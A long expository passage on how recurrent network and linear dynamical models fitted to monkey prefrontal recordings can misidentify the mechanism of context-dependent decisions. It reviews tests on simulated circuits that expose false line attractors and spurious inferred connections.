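Aoi and colleagues found that the motion and colour signals were still present in the monkeys but had rotated into other directions, which helps explain why they seemed to fade there but not in the task-trained network. The activity typically moved outward along one direction before it began to rotate. The stimulus and the choice stopped becoming easier to decode at about the time the rotation began, which suggests that the rotating activity was holding information and no longer gathering it.

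Some models fitted to recorded activity describe the path it takes but contain no dynamics that could produce that path. In *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, Cohen, Aoi and colleagues (2020) fitted a recurrent network with one unit for each recorded neuron, training it to reproduce both the monkeys' choices and their neural responses. Adding the recordings to the loss produced a grid of fixed points for different stimulus conditions, instead of the line attractor that networks usually learn from the task alone. However, a network with 700 units can have 490,000 recurrent weights, and many different sets of weights might fit the same averaged responses.

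### Two mechanisms with the same fit

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, used much simpler models and fitted two rival mechanisms side by side. Their data were the averaged responses of 727 units in monkey A and 574 in monkey F on correct trials, during the 750 milliseconds of moving dots. Each model was a linear dynamical system that advanced in steps of 50 milliseconds:

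x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t)  
y(t) = C x(t) + d

The vector x holds a few "latent" variables, which nobody records directly. The matrix A describes the recurrent dynamics, u contains the motion and colour inputs, and the columns of B are the directions in which those inputs push x. The matrix C converts x into the firing rates y of all the neurons, and d is a constant.

Nobody had recorded the inputs to prefrontal cortex, so the fit had to estimate them from the same data as everything else. This is risky, because a sufficiently complicated input could produce any activity at all without help from the recurrent dynamics. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues therefore penalised large inputs:

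cost = mean squared error + λ · Σ|Bu|²

where the sum runs over every time step, stimulus and context, and λ was 10⁻⁵. They also required the input for a given direction of evidence to follow the same time course at every strength, changing only in size.

In a linear system, an input has the same effect whatever the current state. The context cue in Mante and colleagues' network moves the state to a new region, but in a linear model that move can't by itself make an input matter in one context and not in the other. Either A or B has to change. In one class of models, A differed between contexts and B stayed the same, as in the task-trained network. In the other, A stayed the same and B could change in both direction and strength.

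The experiment used 36 combinations of six motion levels and six colour levels. To choose the number of dimensions, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues left out one combination at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the activity for the missing one. The models could do this because each motion and colour level also appeared in other combinations. Both classes predicted best with three input dimensions each for motion and colour. The class with changing dynamics needed 16 latent dimensions and the class with changing inputs needed 18, although four would be enough to describe the motion, colour, context and choice. They then fitted 100 models of each class from random starting values to check that the mechanism didn't depend on those values.

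The two classes fitted about equally well, and the best models explained 27% of the variance. The figure is low partly because the researchers hadn't smoothed the data and had included neurons that fired less than once a second. A much more flexible model, in which an input's effect on activity could vary freely from one moment to the next, did hardly any better, so the restriction to linear dynamics probably did not limit the fit much.

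A model in which context changed only the starting state fit the recordings much worse than the two main classes did, as did models with only one input dimension for motion and one for colour. A third class, in which both the dynamics and the inputs could change, fit no better than the two main classes.

Both main classes also reproduced the published trajectories along the motion, colour and choice axes. This weakens one of the arguments Mante and colleagues used in 2013 to reject changing input directions, which was that the measured axes hardly differed between contexts. In monkey A's fits with changing inputs, the motion input turned by an average of 33 degrees between contexts and the colour input by 25 degrees. Each input was also moderately weaker when it was irrelevant. These changes were enough to account for the selective integration, yet the input-related features of the trajectories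 looked largely stable.

The earlier two-variable example shows how such a tie can arise. A pulse enters x₂, and the cue changes a from 2 to 0 when the pulse is irrelevant. In a rival system, a is always 0. The pulse also enters x₂, but when it is relevant, a second input of strength 2exp(−t) goes directly into x₁. In both systems, a relevant pulse gives x₁ = 2(1 − exp(−t)) and x₂ = exp(−t), and an irrelevant pulse leaves x₁ at zero. Averages of x₁ and x₂ over trials therefore can't distinguish the two systems, however precise they are. But if an experimenter raises x₂ by 1 during a relevant trial, this eventually adds 2 to x₁ in the first system and nothing in the second.

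A good fit thus shows only that a mechanism is able to produce the recorded averages.

### Where the two classes agree

Some findings don't depend on which class is right. In both, the largest eigenvalue of A was close to 1. In a system that advances in steps, this means that activity along the corresponding eigenvector persists, as on a line attractor. But many other patterns also decayed slowly, taking more than 224 milliseconds to fall to 37% of their starting size. These slow patterns made up 35 to 55% of all patterns, compared with 20 to 22% when Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted the same models to a task-trained network.

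In both classes, the relevant evidence first affected patterns that rotated and decayed fairly quickly. The choice signal later moved to patterns that persisted without rotating. The fits to the task-trained network did not show this sequence, and they needed essentially one input dimension for each feature. Prefrontal cortex therefore seems to differ from the task-trained network in ways that the original comparison did not reveal. But the evidence for the two phases was weaker in monkey F, whose colour signals were weak or absent.

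The order of the phases also conflicts with Aoi and colleagues' interpretation. They described activity that first moves straight and later rotates, and they interpreted the late rotation as a feature of prefrontal dynamics. In the linear models, rotating dynamics mainly shape the early response. The late trajectory can still curve because it combines inputs with several patterns that decay at different rates. The two analyses used the same recordings and share an author, Mante, but they attribute similar trajectories to different dynamics.

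### What would separate them

The two classes make different predictions about the signals that reach prefrontal cortex and about its response to a disturbance. For monkey A:

| | Dynamics change with context | Inputs change with context |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant input, compared with relevant | Same, by design | Motion 38% weaker, colour 22% weaker |
| Slowly decaying patterns | 35–41% | 55% |
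| Activity after a brief push | Often grows, then fades | Fades |

If the inputs change, signals in sensory areas should be weaker when a feature is irrelevant. Reductions of 38% and 22% are within the range of some attention effects measured there, although other studies found weaker or stronger effects. The input directions also have to turn, which could happen if the signals come from several areas or groups of neurons that attention affects separately. If the dynamics change instead, sensory areas can send the same signals in both contexts.

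Recording from sensory areas during the task would therefore help, but might not settle the matter. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues point out that nonlinear processes inside prefrontal cortex could also alter an input after it arrives. Sensory areas might then send the same signals in both contexts even though the fitted inputs differ.

Disturbing prefrontal activity would be a more direct test. The models with changing dynamics are strongly non-normal: the eigenvectors of A are far from perpendicular. In such a system, a disturbance can grow for a while even if activity along each eigenvector would decay on its own. The researchers simulated brief pushes along the 20 directions in which the recorded activity varied most. Several of these pushes grew in the models with changing dynamics but faded in the models with changing inputs. The difference was consistent across the 100 fits of each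 class.

To see it, an experimenter would have to measure the response of the whole population, because the average effects along the choice axis were similar. Briefly removing the motion or colour signal from the dots would be easier than stimulating neurons, but the predicted differences were small. The third class gave intermediate results, so an experiment might place prefrontal cortex somewhere between the two mechanisms and not identify either as the sole one. (Pagan and colleagues used brief pulses of evidence in rats for a similar purpose.)

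Natural variation between trials could substitute for these pushes, since random disturbances also spread through the recurrent connections. Using it would require simultaneous recordings of many neurons, which the 2013 data don't include.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both classes of model to a task-trained network whose inputs were the same in both contexts by design. Both classes fitted it equally well, even though only one had the right kind of mechanism. The other needed very many latent dimensions and extreme amplification, which might have alerted researchers that its mechanism was wrong. Neither class showed these features when fitted to the monkeys' recorded activity.

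### A small circuit within a large population

A linear model describes the dynamics without identifying the connections behind them. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, instead looked for a small circuit with interpretable connections inside the activity of a large population. Their circuit has eight nodes, one for each context, direction of motion, colour of dots and choice:

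y = Qx  
dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)  
z = w_out x

Here y is the activity of all the neurons and x is the activity of the eight nodes. Each column of Q is the pattern across the neurons that represents one node. The columns are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The nodes influence one another through the weights w_rec, receive the task inputs u through w_in, and produce the choice z through w_out. The function f sets negative values to zero.

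The fit adjusts Q and all three sets of weights together to minimise both the error between y and Qx and the error between the required choice and w_out x. The small circuit therefore has to perform the task as well as reproduce activity.

Langdon and Engel first tested the method on a task-trained network of 50 units. The fitted circuit reproduced the network's activity with an r² of 0.96. In the circuit, each colour or motion node excited the choice node for its correct response. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. The circuit therefore suppressed irrelevant evidence before it could affect the choice, as in many older hand-built models.

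They could check this result because they knew the network's weights, which the fit hadn't used. If the circuit is right, the large weight matrix W_rec should satisfy

QᵀW_recQ = w_rec

at least approximately. The two sides had a correlation of 0.89.

The same relationship translates a change in the small circuit into a change in the large network. Strengthening or weakening the connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to W_rec, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q. When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, irrelevant colour influenced the full network's choices on motion trials, as the circuit had predicted. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node made the network choose right less often on colour trials, also as predicted.

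These are strong tests because the matching changes were spread across the whole weight matrix and nobody had fitted the circuit to their effects. Langdon and Engel warn that a good fit alone doesn't guarantee the right mechanism.

Langdon and Engel then trained 200 networks from different random weights and fitted 100 circuits to each, keeping the ten best. Circuits fitted to the same network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their weights. Across networks, the solutions fell into three clusters, all of which used suppression. In two clusters, some sensory nodes were inhibited more strongly, and stronger self-excitation compensated for this. The networks also had the rotating selection vector that Mante and colleagues had described, which Langdon and Engel interpret as a local linear description of the same inhibitory circuit.

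### Does prefrontal cortex suppress the irrelevant signal?

Langdon and Engel also fitted the circuit to the recordings from monkeys A and F. Context nodes again inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes, and the irrelevant signals were much weaker along the circuit's motion and colour axes. This contradicts the original finding that irrelevant signals reach prefrontal cortex at nearly full strength.

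The circuit reproduced activity well within the eight-dimensional space defined by Q, with an r² of 0.88 in monkey A and 0.76 in monkey F. But that space contained only 11% of the total variance in monkey A and 7% in monkey F, whereas eight dimensions contained nearly all the variance in the task-trained network. The circuit may describe the part of the monkeys' activity that matters for the task, but the successful tests on the network don't establish this, because nobody could check or change the monkeys' connections in the same way.

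When the researchers set all the recurrent weights to zero and repeated the fit, the irrelevant signals were much less suppressed, as in the earlier analyses. They argue that methods that leave out interactions between the task variables find signals that are present in the activity but don't drive behaviour. In a task-trained network, they found an axis along which irrelevant motion was easy to decode. Pushing the activity along this axis had little effect on the network's choices, while an equally large push along the circuit's motion axis shifted them.

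The best evidence of this kind for the monkeys comes from their errors. If suppression prevents irrelevant evidence from influencing the choice, it should be weaker on error trials. Langdon and Engel examined trials on which colour and motion indicated different targets, and found that the irrelevant signal was less suppressed on errors in both monkeys and both contexts. This links the signal to behaviour but doesn't show that it caused the errors.

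Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield had earlier claimed, in a 2022 paper, that the same recordings showed suppression of irrelevant inputs. They then joined Mante, Newsome and Sussillo in writing *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (2023), a note on what had probably gone wrong. The direction of motion always indicated the same side for the eye movement, while the red and green targets swapped sides at random. Many neurons in the recorded area respond to the coming eye movement, so when motion was relevant, their activity made the motion signal look stronger. The same signal therefore looked weaker when it was irrelevant. Simulated data based on the original mechanism, which does not suppress the inputs, produced the same apparent effect. Flesch and colleagues concluded that the monkey recordings were consistent with largely unsuppressed inputs.

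Their note concerns the 2022 analysis, not the latent circuit. Langdon and Engel report that a correlation between choice and activity along their sensory axes doesn't explain their result. Still, including recurrent interactions isn't enough to make suppression appear. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also include them in their models, and one class of these models fitted the recordings with equally strong inputs in both contexts. They warn that simpler models "may miss potentially important features of the measured activity", and cite an earlier version of Langdon and Engel's work among those models.

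In both accounts, irrelevant evidence reaches prefrontal cortex and is weakened there, but the mechanism differs. In the models with changing dynamics, an irrelevant input arrives at full strength but fades faster than a relevant one, whereas in the latent circuit, inhibition inside the circuit weakens it. The error trials support some form of selective weakening, but the averaged recordings haven't established which.

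### Mechanisms that a model cannot contain

A fit can only find mechanisms that its model is able to express. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, give a clear example using networks of limited rank. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. In a rank-one network of N units, the recurrent weights are

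J = m nᵀ/N

so the recurrent connections read the activity through a single pattern n and feed it back through a single pattern m.

Such a network can perform the context task, but only by changing its inputs. To see why, describe its state by the firing rates r. Near a fixed point, a small displacement changes according to

τ dδr/dt = −δr + GJδr

where G is a diagonal matrix containing each unit's gain, the slope of its response at that point. A context cue can change the gains. The selection vector s must satisfy sᵀGJ = sᵀ for a displacement along the line attractor to persist. Substituting J gives (sᵀGm/N)nᵀ = sᵀ. The part in brackets is a single number, so s always points along n, whatever the gains are. An input with weights I enters the rates along GI, though, and that direction does change with the gains.

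Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in trained rank-one networks, where the selection vector kept its direction across contexts while the input direction turned. The irrelevant input was still clearly visible in these networks' activity. Anyone who fitted only rank-one networks to prefrontal recordings would therefore find changing inputs, even if the brain turned its selection vector instead. Zhang and colleagues also built a rank-three network that turned its selection vector while its inputs stayed the same. Among 3,892 trained networks without a limit on rank, those with higher-dimensional connections relied more on changes in the selection vector (rank correlation 0.92).

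Low-dimensional recorded activity may not be enough to justify a small model. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that clamping the activity of its networks showed that the main low-dimensional dynamics mattered causally. But finding these dynamics wasn't enough to identify the parts of the circuit that most influenced performance. Additional connections that barely changed the main dynamics made the networks more accurate and adaptable.

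More flexible models avoid excluding mechanisms in advance, but they make it more likely that different mechanisms will fit the recordings equally well. Zhang and colleagues found a measure of neural activity that tracked how much each of their trained networks relied on a changing selection vector, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They then built two networks with identical activity, one that changed its selection vector and one that changed its inputs, so no measure based on activity alone could tell them apart. The researchers suggest that identifying the mechanism in an animal may also require disturbing the activity and mapping the connections between neurons.

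## Tests on simulated circuits whose mechanism is known

When a model fits recordings from cortex, researchers cannot check its mechanism against the true one, which is unknown. They can, however, test their methods on a simulated circuit that they built and whose mechanism they know. They record from it as an experimenter would, often from a small share of its neurons and with added noise, then run the usual analysis and compare the result with the known mechanism. Langdon and Engel did this when they checked their latent circuit against the weights of a task-trained network. AI researchers test interpretability methods in much the same way.

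The best-known test of this kind is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, down to its individual transistors. They treated the transistors like neurons, measuring their activity and removing them one at a time while the chip ran three video games. Some removals stopped one game but not the other two. The transistors involved carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The analyses found real patterns in the data, which were complete and noise-free, but did not reveal how the chip processes information. However, an engineered chip is a poor model of cortex, and later tests used circuits much closer to the ones neuroscientists propose.

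### Connections that aren't there

Researchers often try to infer which neurons are connected from the neurons' activity alone. Das and Fiete (2020) tested this method in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they arranged simulated neurons in a ring and gave every neuron the same "Mexican hat" profile of weights onto the others. They multiplied all the recurrent weights by a single number, r, which let them strengthen the connections without changing the wiring.

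With strong weights, the ring generated its own activity patterns, as a memory circuit does, and neurons with no direct connection became highly correlated. A wide range of inference methods then wrongly inferred connections between them. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) adds that the bias remains no matter how much data the analyst has, even with access to every neuron.

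The error arises because the statistical model doesn't match the circuit's real dynamics. Suppose neuron A takes values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Neurons B and C are not connected to each other, and each receives A³ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who assumes all effects are linear uses a regression to predict B from A and C. The best linear prediction from A alone is 0.6A, which leaves A³ − 0.6A unexplained, and C contains the same leftover signal. The regression therefore gives C a weight of 0.70, as if C excited B.

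More data makes the estimate of this false weight more precise but no smaller. Using A³ instead would give zero. If the variance of the private noise is ten times as large, the false weight falls to 0.19. The error is largest when neurons share most of their activity, so strong recurrence makes it serious. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* likewise finds larger errors in more strongly coupled systems when unobserved activity also influences the recorded neurons.

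### Attractors that appear because neurons are missing

A more modest aim is to recover the general form of the dynamics, such as whether a circuit has a line attractor, without identifying every connection. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that even this can fail when most neurons are not recorded.

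They built two circuits of 500 neurons that add up an input over time. One had a line attractor. The other passed the signal along a chain of patterns, none of which sustained itself, much like Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity memory networks. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear dynamical system with five latent dimensions to the recordings. They also gave the model the true input, which an experimenter would rarely know.

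The model reproduced the recorded activity of both circuits very well, and each fitted version had one pattern that decayed far more slowly than the rest. A common measure of this gap is the line attractor score, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants. Nair and colleagues, who reported an approximate line attractor for aggression in the hypothalamus in 2023, interpreted scores above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both fitted versions scored above 6, which means that their slowest pattern lasted over 64 times as long as the next slowest, even though the chain itself had no such pattern.

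The effect appears even in the simplest case, a chain of D neurons in which each neuron drives the next:

τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + noise  
τ dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₃ + noise  
…  
τ dx_D/dt = −x_D + noise

No neuron excites itself, directly or through a loop, so every true time constant is τ. Suppose an experimenter records only x₁, at the end of the chain, and fits

τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a·x₁ + noise

The model has no x₂, so the fit chooses the a for which a·x₁ best predicts x₂. That value is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₁. Let V be the variance of x₁, in units of the variance that an isolated neuron would have. V can stay constant only if the leak balances the noise and the input from x₂, which requires V = cov(x₁, x₂) + 1. Therefore

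a = (V − 1)/V = 1 − 1/V

and the apparent time constant is τ/(1 − a) = V·τ. The covariance formula that Qian and colleagues derive gives V as the sum of the first D terms of 1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …, where term m, counting from zero, is the binomial coefficient (2m choose m) divided by 4ᵐ.

| Neurons in the chain | Fitted self-excitation, a | Apparent time constant | True time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
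| 1 | 0 | τ | τ |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5τ | τ |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5τ | τ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3τ | τ |
| 500 | 0.96 | 25.2τ | τ |

These values assume unlimited data, so a longer recording would not correct them. Recording a second neuron doesn't help much either. For the last two neurons in a chain of 500, the fitted eigenvalues are 0.96 and 0.007, which correspond to time constants of about 25τ and τ, and the line attractor score is 4.6. Qian and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of recorded neurons, the largest eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach zero as the chain gets longer. The fitted model reproduces the recorded stretch of the chain but replaces everything upstream with a neuron that excites itself.

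The opposite mistake, missing a real line attractor, is less likely. When the true circuit was a line attractor with symmetric connections, the fit recovered it even from a small fraction of the neurons. Failing to find a line attractor would therefore be evidence against such a circuit, but finding one doesn't rule out a chain. The same doubt applies to the near-persistent patterns that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found in both of their model classes for monkeys.

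Fits to other simulated circuits also produced false structures. When the true circuit had a rank-two weight matrix and no slow patterns, a model fitted to 5% of its neurons had an approximate line attractor. With a rank-three matrix, the fitted model had a plane of nearly persistent states. In nonlinear networks, the fitted models could contain stable fixed points or repeating cycles that the true circuit lacked. Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, including backpropagation through time, and all four gave the wrong attractor structure. Adding 200 hidden units to represent the missing neurons didn't prevent these errors.

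Recording every neuron might not be enough if the analysis then compresses their activity. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of latent dimensions that explains most of the variance, and for the chain they would choose at most two. A model with so few dimensions can't hold a long chain, so it can only produce a long memory through a pattern that sustains itself, which biases the analysis toward line attractors.

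### What good predictions can miss

To avoid overinterpreting a fit, researchers often test the model on held-out data. If it predicts those data well, they study its mechanism as a guide to the brain's. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, tested this practice with a flexible but easily interpreted model, which represents neural dynamics as movement through a landscape where each valley is a stable state. An extra valley in the fitted landscape therefore implies an extra stable state in the circuit, which may not exist.

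The fitting procedure passed through many models that predicted the data equally well but did not match the correct hypothesis. Testing on held-out data reveals a false feature only if that feature makes the predictions worse. A small extra valley in a region that the activity rarely reaches may hardly affect the predictions.

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (called a benchmark in an earlier version), tested which scores detect which errors in fitted models. They trained networks on five tasks, including the three-bit flip-flop and the control of a simulated arm, and generated random spikes from the units' activity. They then fitted models to the spikes and compared these models with the original networks. All their main scores except co-smoothing have a maximum of 1, which means a perfect match. Co-smoothing measures how much a model improves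 on predicting each neuron's average rate.

| Score | What it checks | Needs the true circuit? | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate R² | Predicted firing rates | Yes | Invented features, wrong inputs |
| Co-smoothing | Spikes of neurons withheld from the model | No | Invented features, wrong inputs |
| State R² | Whether the true activity accounts for the model's latent activity | Yes | Wrong inputs |
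| Cycle-consistency | Whether the model's firing rates account for its latent activity | No | Wrong inputs, features with slight effects on the rates |
| Input R² | Inferred inputs | Yes | – |

In one experiment, they fitted 35 models with between 2 and 64 latent dimensions to the flip-flop network and gave them the true inputs. The smallest models were too simple to predict the firing rates well. The largest predicted the rates well but produced extra latent activity that had no counterpart in the network. Cycle-consistency detected this activity without access to the network's true latent activity, because the extra activity had little effect on the predicted rates and so could not be recovered from them. The Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distributions of predicted and observed activity, tracked how well the models predicted the rates but was insensitive to the extra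 latent activity.

A model that predicts better can give a worse account of the mechanism, so choosing models by their predictions can mislead. In a memory task modelled on the hippocampus, the true network stored a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation, but the fitted model's latent activity suggested that the stimulus was stored in different average firing rates. As Versteeg and colleagues increased the number of latent dimensions, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

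The failures were worse when the model had to infer its inputs. Versteeg and colleagues used LFADS, a popular model in which one part infers the inputs and another generates the dynamics. When the penalty on the inputs was weak, the inferred inputs produced activity that the dynamics should have generated. The inferred activity was still almost identical to the true activity, and co-smoothing and cycle-consistency could both be high. Yet the model had none of the relevant fixed points, so anyone who analysed it would have concluded that the circuit stored its memories somewhere other than at those points.

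A stronger penalty on large inputs gave more accurate estimates of the inputs and the right fixed points, until it became so strong that the model fitted poorly. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also penalised large inputs for this reason, but they had no recorded inputs to check the result against. Versteeg and colleagues warn that a penalty that works on one data set probably won't work on a different kind of data, and they cannot score input accuracy without the true inputs.

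### Whether similarity scores find the right architecture

Many researchers compare candidate networks with the brain and favour the one with the highest similarity score, instead of fitting the dynamics. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this method on models of vision in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They replaced the brain recordings with activity from an artificial network of known architecture, then checked whether they could use the standard scores to identify that architecture among a set of candidates.

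The tests compared networks using linear regression, which predicts each recorded unit from the candidate's units, and centred kernel alignment, which compares representational geometry. The scores varied a good deal in how well they identified the right network, and their success depended on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as the choice of images. They were also of limited use for identifying broader design features. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has a similar weakness, since it rated some untrained networks as more similar to a trained network than a second trained network was.

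A very low similarity score can still count against a model. But a ranking of candidates is weak evidence about mechanism until somebody shows that the same score, with the same stimuli and a similar number of neurons, can recover a known mechanism. Scores designed for dynamics might do better. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) proposes using test cases with known attractors to check similarity scores, and suggests they could join a larger benchmark.

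### Structure that only learning reveals

Some differences between circuits leave no trace in their activity at all. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, worked out what these differences are in a linear network of N neurons with rank-one recurrent weights:

dh/dt = −h + u(vᵀh)/N + m·x(t)  
output = zᵀh/N

Here h is the network's activity, x is the input, m holds the input weights, u and v make up the recurrent weights, and z holds the output weights. The output depends only on four dot products, z·m, z·u, v·m and v·u. Six other quantities (m·u, z·v and the lengths of the four vectors) don't affect the output, but they do affect how the network changes when gradient descent trains it further.

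A network of two neurons without recurrent connections shows why. Its input weights are m = (1, 0), so only the first neuron becomes active. The output weights are z = (1, 0) in one version and z = (1, 3) in another. The second neuron is silent in both, so the two versions have the same activity and behaviour. Under gradient descent, the product z·m changes at a rate proportional to |m|² + |z|², which is 2 in the first version and 11 in the second. The second version starts learning 5.5 times as fast because its silent neuron already has a strong connection to the output.

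Ger and Barak built two larger networks that matched on the four visible quantities but not on the other six. The networks had the same outputs and the same two activity coordinates, along m and u, even with noise added to the input. When training began, however, their outputs diverged, and only one network went through a long plateau. The ten quantities together predicted both learning curves.

An experimenter who recorded every neuron might be able to detect some of the six quantities, because the lengths of m and u and the angle between them affect how strongly individual neurons respond. The lengths of v and z and the angle between them have no such effect.

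With this approach, an experimenter could learn about a circuit's connections by teaching the animal something new, without stimulating any neurons. But the inference depends on the learning rule. When Ger and Barak trained a network on one task, then another, then the first again, plain gradient descent restored even the invisible quantities to their earlier values, but adding noise to the training targets made those quantities drift. Nobody knows the brain's learning rule well enough to infer its connections from a learning curve, so for now the result is mainly a warning that much about a circuit may not be visible in its activity.

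### How far the failures carry over to the brain

One objection applies to all these tests: a simulated circuit is only as informative as it is realistic. A method that fails on an artificial chain of neurons might work well in cortex if cortex has no such chains. Qian and colleagues describe their numerical results as proofs of concept, not estimates of how often the error occurs. Versteeg and colleagues say that the choices made in a simulation can strongly affect which fitted models do best.

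How much a success shows also depends on how realistic the test system is. Many methods first succeeded on standard mathematical systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. These systems usually have little or no outside input and perform no task, so success on them doesn't show whether a method can separate a circuit's own dynamics from the signals it receives. The toolkit's circuits do have inputs and tasks, but a random process added to the network afterwards generates the spikes, and most of the toolkit's scores assume a simple relationship between latent activity and firing rates. In the arm-control task, even a linear model appeared to capture the activity, because its rich inputs already contained much of the structure.

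The reply is weaker against the failures than it seems, because the simulated tests were in some ways easier than real experiments. Qian and colleagues matched the student's neurons to the teacher's and used inputs that were either known or simple noise. The bias that Das and Fiete found appeared even when every neuron was observed. Real recordings add other difficulties, and there is little reason to expect these to cancel the errors. A failure in simulation can't prove that a particular claim about cortex is false, but it means the claim needs evidence beyond a good fit.

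*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that reconstructed dynamics can differ widely from the true dynamics when an extremely small fraction of neurons is recorded, and argues for large-scale recordings. Recording more neurons would solve only part of the problem, because the bias Das and Fiete found persisted even with complete observation.

Genkin and Engel propose comparing models fitted to different samples of data. Only real features, not those that come from noise, should appear in all of them. Neuroscience News' *How to Figure Out What You Don’t Know* notes that this won't always work. The comparison can't remove an error that every sample shares, such as the false line attractor, which would reappear in each new recording of the same few neurons. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reports a related limit in models fitted to simulated neurons that follow the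 Hodgkin–Huxley equations for spiking. Extra components made the models' descriptions of the hidden state vary less from fit to fit, but this didn't establish that the models had recovered the true dynamics.

Versteeg and colleagues recommend judging a model on several criteria at once and testing the method on simulated data that resemble the planned recordings. When inputs are unknown, they expect researchers to need both direct perturbations and recordings from several brain areas.

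Anatomical knowledge can also rule out false solutions. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used an automated search for models of a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed this connection and relied on false recurrent dynamics within the second group. A model given a map of the possible connections between the two groups, but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of signs and strengths. When the researchers pushed both models into an extreme state, the unconstrained model produced oscillations that the simulated circuit didn't have, while the model with the map responded much as the circuit did.

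Das and Fiete suggest pushing the circuit far from its usual activity with a simple input that suppresses the whole network, then recording what happens next. With enough such data, they write, even a basic correlation analysis could estimate the connections much better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. Qian and colleagues also regard direct perturbation as the obvious way to confirm an attractor, but they leave open how precisely it would have to target neurons to tell a line attractor from a chain.

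## A theory of the possible mechanisms and an experiment that tells some of them apart

An experimenter can perturb a neural circuit without manipulating its neurons directly, by giving the animal a brief pulse of evidence at a precisely known time. Pagan and colleagues designed a task for rats around such pulses. They also derived mathematically how a circuit with a line attractor could use a pulse in one context and ignore it in another, which showed them which mechanisms the pulses could distinguish.

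### Three ways to ignore a pulse

In a linearised circuit with a line attractor, a pulse i finally moves the choice by s · i, where s is the selection vector. To solve the task, a circuit needs a larger s · i when the pulse is relevant (R) than when it is irrelevant (I). Pagan and colleagues rewrote the difference as

Δ(s · i) = s_R · i_R − s_I · i_I = Δs · ī + s̄ · Δi

Here Δ means the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar means the average of the two. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation, because the terms that mix the two contexts cancel.

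The term Δs · ī is selection vector modulation, in which the pulse arrives in the same way but the recurrent dynamics process it differently. The term s̄ · Δi reflects a change in the input, which Pagan and colleagues split by direction. They call a change along the line attractor direct input modulation and a change perpendicular to it indirect input modulation. An indirect change affects the choice only after the recurrent dynamics have carried the activity back to the line.

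The earlier two-variable circuit can implement any of these mechanisms. In that circuit, x₂ decays and feeds into the choice variable x₁ with strength a. The line attractor points along (1, 0), and the selection vector is (1, a).

| Mechanism | Relevant context | Irrelevant context | Difference in the choice at time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | a = 1, input (0, 1) | a = 0, input (0, 1) | 1 − e^(−t) |
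| Indirect input modulation | a = 1, input (0, 1) | a = 1, no input | 1 − e^(−t) |
| Direct input modulation | a = 0, input (1, 1) | a = 0, input (0, 1) | 1 |

In every row, the pulse ends up moving the choice by 1 when it is relevant and by 0 when it is not. With direct input modulation, the full difference between the two cases appears as soon as the pulse arrives. With the other two mechanisms, the difference starts at zero and grows, following exactly the same curve for both.

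A circuit can also mix the mechanisms. Suppose that in the irrelevant context a falls from 1 to 0 and the input also changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The pulse moves the choice by 2 in the relevant context and by 0 in the irrelevant one. Selection vector modulation contributes (0, 1) · (0.5, 1) = 1 to this difference of 2, and direct input modulation contributes (1, 0.5) · (1, 0) = 1. The difference between the contexts starts at 1 and rises to 2.

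Because the decomposition is only algebra, it applies to every circuit with a line attractor that points the same way in both contexts. Pagan and colleagues draw the possibilities as a triangle with one pure mechanism at each corner, and a circuit's position shows how much each mechanism contributes. They also place other groups' models in the triangle in their supplementary discussion. Langdon and Engel's idealised latent circuit uses purely indirect input modulation, because its context nodes inhibit the sensory nodes that feed the choice. A recurrent model from Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) is half direct input modulation and half selection vector modulation. In that model, the cue silences units that both receive the evidence and store the running total.

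As in the linear models of the monkey recordings, input modulation could come from outside the decision-making area, but selection vector modulation requires a change in that area's own dynamics.

### Why the 2013 analysis could find only one mechanism

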